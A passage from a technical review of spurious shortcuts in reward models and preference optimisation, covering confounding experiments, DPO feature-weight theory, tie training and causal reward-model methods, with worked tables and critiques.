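Positivity in the literal sense is unrealistic for text, because almost every combination of prompt and answers occurs only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, correctness and length, determines the reward, and require only that every combination of these features can occur. The set must include everything that affects people's preferences, and nobody has a complete list. A longer list also makes full overlap rarer, for the reasons given in the section on thin overlap.

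### When two good qualities go together

To measure how much thin overlap harms a reward model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and computed every label from it. They then selected training sets of 15,000 answer pairs, controlling how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following. They trained the reward model on only the texts and labels. In the shifted test, the answer that was better on one quality was always worse on the other.

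The last column of the table shows the share of training pairs in which the two qualities conflict. It is calculated with their formula for normally distributed differences, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted pairs | Training pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 40% |
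| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 14% |

Only pairs in which each answer is better on one quality show how much each quality counts. When one answer is better on both, any model that rewards both qualities predicts the label correctly. A developer who tests on data like the training data therefore sees a loss of only 1.7 points, compared with 6.7 points on the shifted pairs. Even with no correlation, the gap between the two tests is 4.8 points, because conflicting qualities partly cancel and the smaller differences in reward make those pairs harder.

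Both qualities contribute to the reward, so neither is spurious and removing one would not help. The problem is also common. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between the two qualities across UltraFeedback. With unlimited data, the model could still learn the right weights, because some conflicting pairs always remain.

### Helpful and harmless answers

Their second experiment uses the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. The two groups wrote different prompts, and those who judged harmlessness often tried to provoke bad behaviour. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the objective that each pair's rater had not judged. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective, from half the time, as in random assignment, to always.

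They compared three reward models that all received the rater's objective. The basic model took it as an extra input. The two-headed model computed one representation of the text and had a separate output network for each objective. The adversarial model added a balancing penalty, of the kind described earlier, to keep that representation from revealing the objective. Each training set had 30,000 examples. The table gives accuracy on test examples where prompt type and objective did not match.

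| Prompt type matches objective in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When prompt type and objective always matched, all three models scored below 55 per cent (guessing gives 50), and the adversarial model scored lowest. On matching test examples, the same models scored 64 to 68 per cent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure.

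The two-headed model seems to be better than the basic model in general, with no special resistance to the link between prompts and objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar credit its design with greater robustness to that link, but its advantage over the basic model is largest, at 2.9 points, when there is no link, and shrinks to 0.4 points when 90 per cent of the examples match. The adversarial penalty helps more when the link is strong, as a method that removes a shortcut should. It adds 0.8 points to the two-headed model when there is no link and about 2.7 when 80 or 90 per cent of the examples match.

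The models are given each rater's objective, so the confounder is observed, although Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present this as a study of confounding. The rows differ in overlap. A dataset that did not record the objective would be harder to correct, and they acknowledge that real data usually don't record it.

### Does preference training always learn shortcuts?

In 2026 a separate line of work asked whether shortcuts would disappear with enough comparisons. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalizing term. The loss for one comparison is then

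−log σ(β w · Δ),

where Δ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, w is the change in the weights during training, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. A reward model with linear scores has the same loss with β = 1.

Take two features, quality and length. Let μ_q and μ_s be the average differences in quality and length between preferred and rejected answers, V_q and V_s the averages of the squared differences, and C the average of their product. As long as β w · Δ stays small, the gradient of the loss is approximately linear in w. Setting it to zero gives the weight on length:

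w_s = (2/β) · (V_q μ_s − C μ_q) / (V_q V_s − C²).

According to the theorem, which covers any number of features, spurious features "generically" get a non-zero weight if preferred answers have more of them on average (μ_s ≠ 0) or if the features correlate with quality (C ≠ 0). These quantities are properties of the training distribution, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not change the weight.

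"Generically" excludes cases where the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues treat these cases as negligible, but the ideal dataset is one of them. Suppose the answers in every pair differ by one unit in both quality and length, and the longer answer is better in 75 per cent of pairs. If annotators choose the better answer 70 per cent of the time and ignore length, then μ_q = 0.4, C = 0.5 and μ_s = 0.2, so the numerator is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. The table compares this case with two others in which annotators choose the better answer equally often. Weights are in units of 2/β.

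| Preferred answer is the longer one in | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs (annotators ignore length) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 65% of pairs | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 50% of pairs | 0.53 | −0.27 |

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) claim in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that preference training makes a model put weight on every feature that correlates with true value, even if no preference in the data is wrong. The first row is a counterexample. The weight on length in this formula is also zero if annotators always choose the better answer.

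Length can still get a weight for three other reasons. Annotators may favour longer answers, as in the second row. The model's features may miss part of what makes an answer good, so that length becomes a proxy for the missing part. Training may also stop before it removes the weight that length gains at the first step. That step changes the weights in proportion to μ_q and μ_s, which gives length a positive weight even in the ideal case. All three seem likely in practice, so the theorem's conclusion may often hold even though its general statement is too strong.

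In the third row, balancing the data so that preferred answers are no longer than rejected ones sets μ_s to zero but leaves C in place, and the model learns to penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style but acknowledges that this doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and facts, so it limits the amount of training instead.

### Tie training

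The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and to pick the "preferred" answer in each at random. The loss function stays the same. If the model's score difference on a tie is m, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2. Since the answers are equally good, the model can reduce m only by giving less weight to the features that differ.

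In the second row of the table, the weight on length is 40 per cent of the weight on quality. By the same approximation, this falls to 24 per cent if ties that differ by one unit of length make up 30 per cent of the training data. With one feature of each kind, ties always shrink the spurious weight. With several spurious features, the proof must also assume that adding ties does not strengthen the combined pull of the training data towards those features. Moya and colleagues say that this assumption rules out badly designed ties, but it is hard to check when nobody can list the features.

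In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Other fields, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, were irrelevant but correlated with value in the training data. The table gives accuracy when that correlation held, disappeared or reversed.

| Training | Correlation holds | Disappears | Reverses |
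|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties added | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties recovered most of the performance lost when the correlation reversed, without reducing performance on familiar data. The middle column is odd, however, because the tie-trained model did worse when the correlation disappeared than when it reversed. A model that still gave the irrelevant fields a small positive weight should show the opposite pattern, so the two test sets probably also differ in difficulty.

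Extra data alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Ties with little contrast in the irrelevant fields raised accuracy under reversal to only 77 per cent. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25 per cent as the number of ordinary comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but ties raised it to about 70 per cent.

The shortcut is unusually useful in the hotel task because the irrelevant fields had a correlation of 0.99 with value in training. In a later version of the task, value also includes a random term for each hotel. The irrelevant fields correlate with the total, so they can help predict a part of it that price, distance and rating can't, and using them is correct based on the training data alone.

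### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on training if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on ordinary comparisons, then keep the ties whose two answers it scores most differently. Selecting them requires only running the model on each tie. They prove that this selection gives the largest expected reduction in reliance on spurious features among methods that use only the score differences. The proof covers small changes to a log-linear model and assumes that ties vary in the same directions as the training data.

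On the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 selected ties gave 92.1 per cent accuracy, against 74.6 for 500 random ones. In a second task, the correct choice was always the safer of two answers, which usually contained more emojis than the other in training and fewer at test time. Selected ties gave 68.4 per cent accuracy and random ones 59.3. A method that requires more computation, because it estimates each tie's effect from gradients, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

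These ties were close to perfect because the researchers made them by changing only the irrelevant fields or deleting the emojis. Human annotators would mistakenly label some pairs as ties when one answer is better. A good model would score the two answers in those pairs very differently, so the selection rule would tend to keep the pairs and train the model to ignore real quality. The experiments could not reveal this problem. They also started from known shortcuts, so they did not test whether ties remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

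### Does it merely change the dataset?

A reader of the post by Thornley and colleagues objected that it seems like cheating to weaken a correlation in the dataset to stop a model from learning it. The reader asked whether ties could separate good answers from those that only look good to a fallible judge.

The researchers agreed that tie training changes the dataset, but argued that this change is especially easy to make because nobody has to name or measure the spurious feature, as long as some ties happen to differ in it. They also accepted that someone has to find answers that really are equally good, and that the method doesn't help with this. If an answer that only looks good fools the judges, they will call it a tie with a good answer, and training on that tie makes the model indifferent between the two. Another commenter suggested using careful judgements to find the ties and quick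 ones for everything else. The researchers replied that this would reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but could not teach the model to recognise differences that the careful judges can't see.

CMLE's weights and generated examples also replace the training distribution with another one, so calling tie training cheating is a weak objection. The important difference is what each method requires its users to know. Users of CMLE must know that no hidden common cause links label and text, while users of tie training must know that two answers are equally good, which annotators can at least try to judge one pair at a time.

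### Other causal reward models

Researchers trained reward models on neutral pairs before the theory of ties was developed. *RRM* (2024) used a causal graph to separate the features that make an answer suit its prompt from those unrelated to the prompt, and added training pairs designed to remove the influence of the unrelated features. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of pair. For the first, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. For the second, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, because neither answers the question.

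Their method, Crome, raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 per cent on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons, with gains of up to 13.2 per cent on safety and 7.2 per cent on reasoning. These gains are larger than any of CMLE's on sentence inference. But the rewritten answers also teach the model directly about accuracy and relevance, so the benchmark scores don't show how much of the improvement came from removing shortcuts. The unrelated questions also carry a risk. Clear writing improves almost any answer, but labelling a clear and a muddled reply to the wrong question as a tie makes the model less likely to reward clarity in general.

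Other methods start from a named shortcut. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests its causal reward model on sycophancy, length and two other biases. Srivastava and colleagues describe its approach as an MMD penalty against factors specified in advance. The choice between its unconditional and conditional versions resembles the one between Veitch and colleagues' marginal and conditional penalties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that its rewards depend much less on length and sycophancy than those of strong alternatives. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added sycophantic phrases to part of a preference dataset. The ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when many training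 examples contained the phrases.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one named shortcut redirects the pressure of training towards other biases. It cites a study in which training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic while its answers became shorter (734 characters instead of 877), so a length penalty would not have caught the change. The paper also notes that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information.

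### Adjusting the model or collecting better data

The easiest remedy is to correct the reward model's scores without changing how it is trained. *CoLD* (2025) studies reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. It fits the model to the biased data, estimates how much of its score comes from length, and subtracts that part when the model is used. Like subtracting log p(t | x) from a classifier, this needs no new judgements. However, the method requires specifying the shortcut and estimating its effect well, and if longer steps really are more informative, the subtraction can also remove some of that information.

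Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to change how people collect the data. Ideally, they would assign prompts and answers at random across a representative group of people. Where that is impractical, they suggest asking people to explain their choices, recording what each person wants from the answer, and generating pairs that differ in a single feature.

In their helpful-harmless results, no adjustment to the model, including the balancing penalty, helped when prompt type and objective always matched. Replacing a tenth of the data with mismatched examples, roughly equivalent to assigning a fifth of the prompts at random, raised the adversarial model from 53.5 to 58.9 per cent, slightly more than half of the improvement from full random assignment. The same change raised the basic model by only 1.0 point. In this rough comparison, a small amount of randomised data therefore helped much more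 with the balancing penalty than without it.

Assigning prompts to judges at random removes the correlation between judge and question, but features of the answers can still be correlated with each other. If one language model writes both answers and its better answers tend to be longer, length and quality stay correlated no matter who judges them. Ties and pairs of answers that differ in one feature address this correlation. Another drawback of random assignment is that someone judging an answer to a stranger's question may not know what the stranger wanted.
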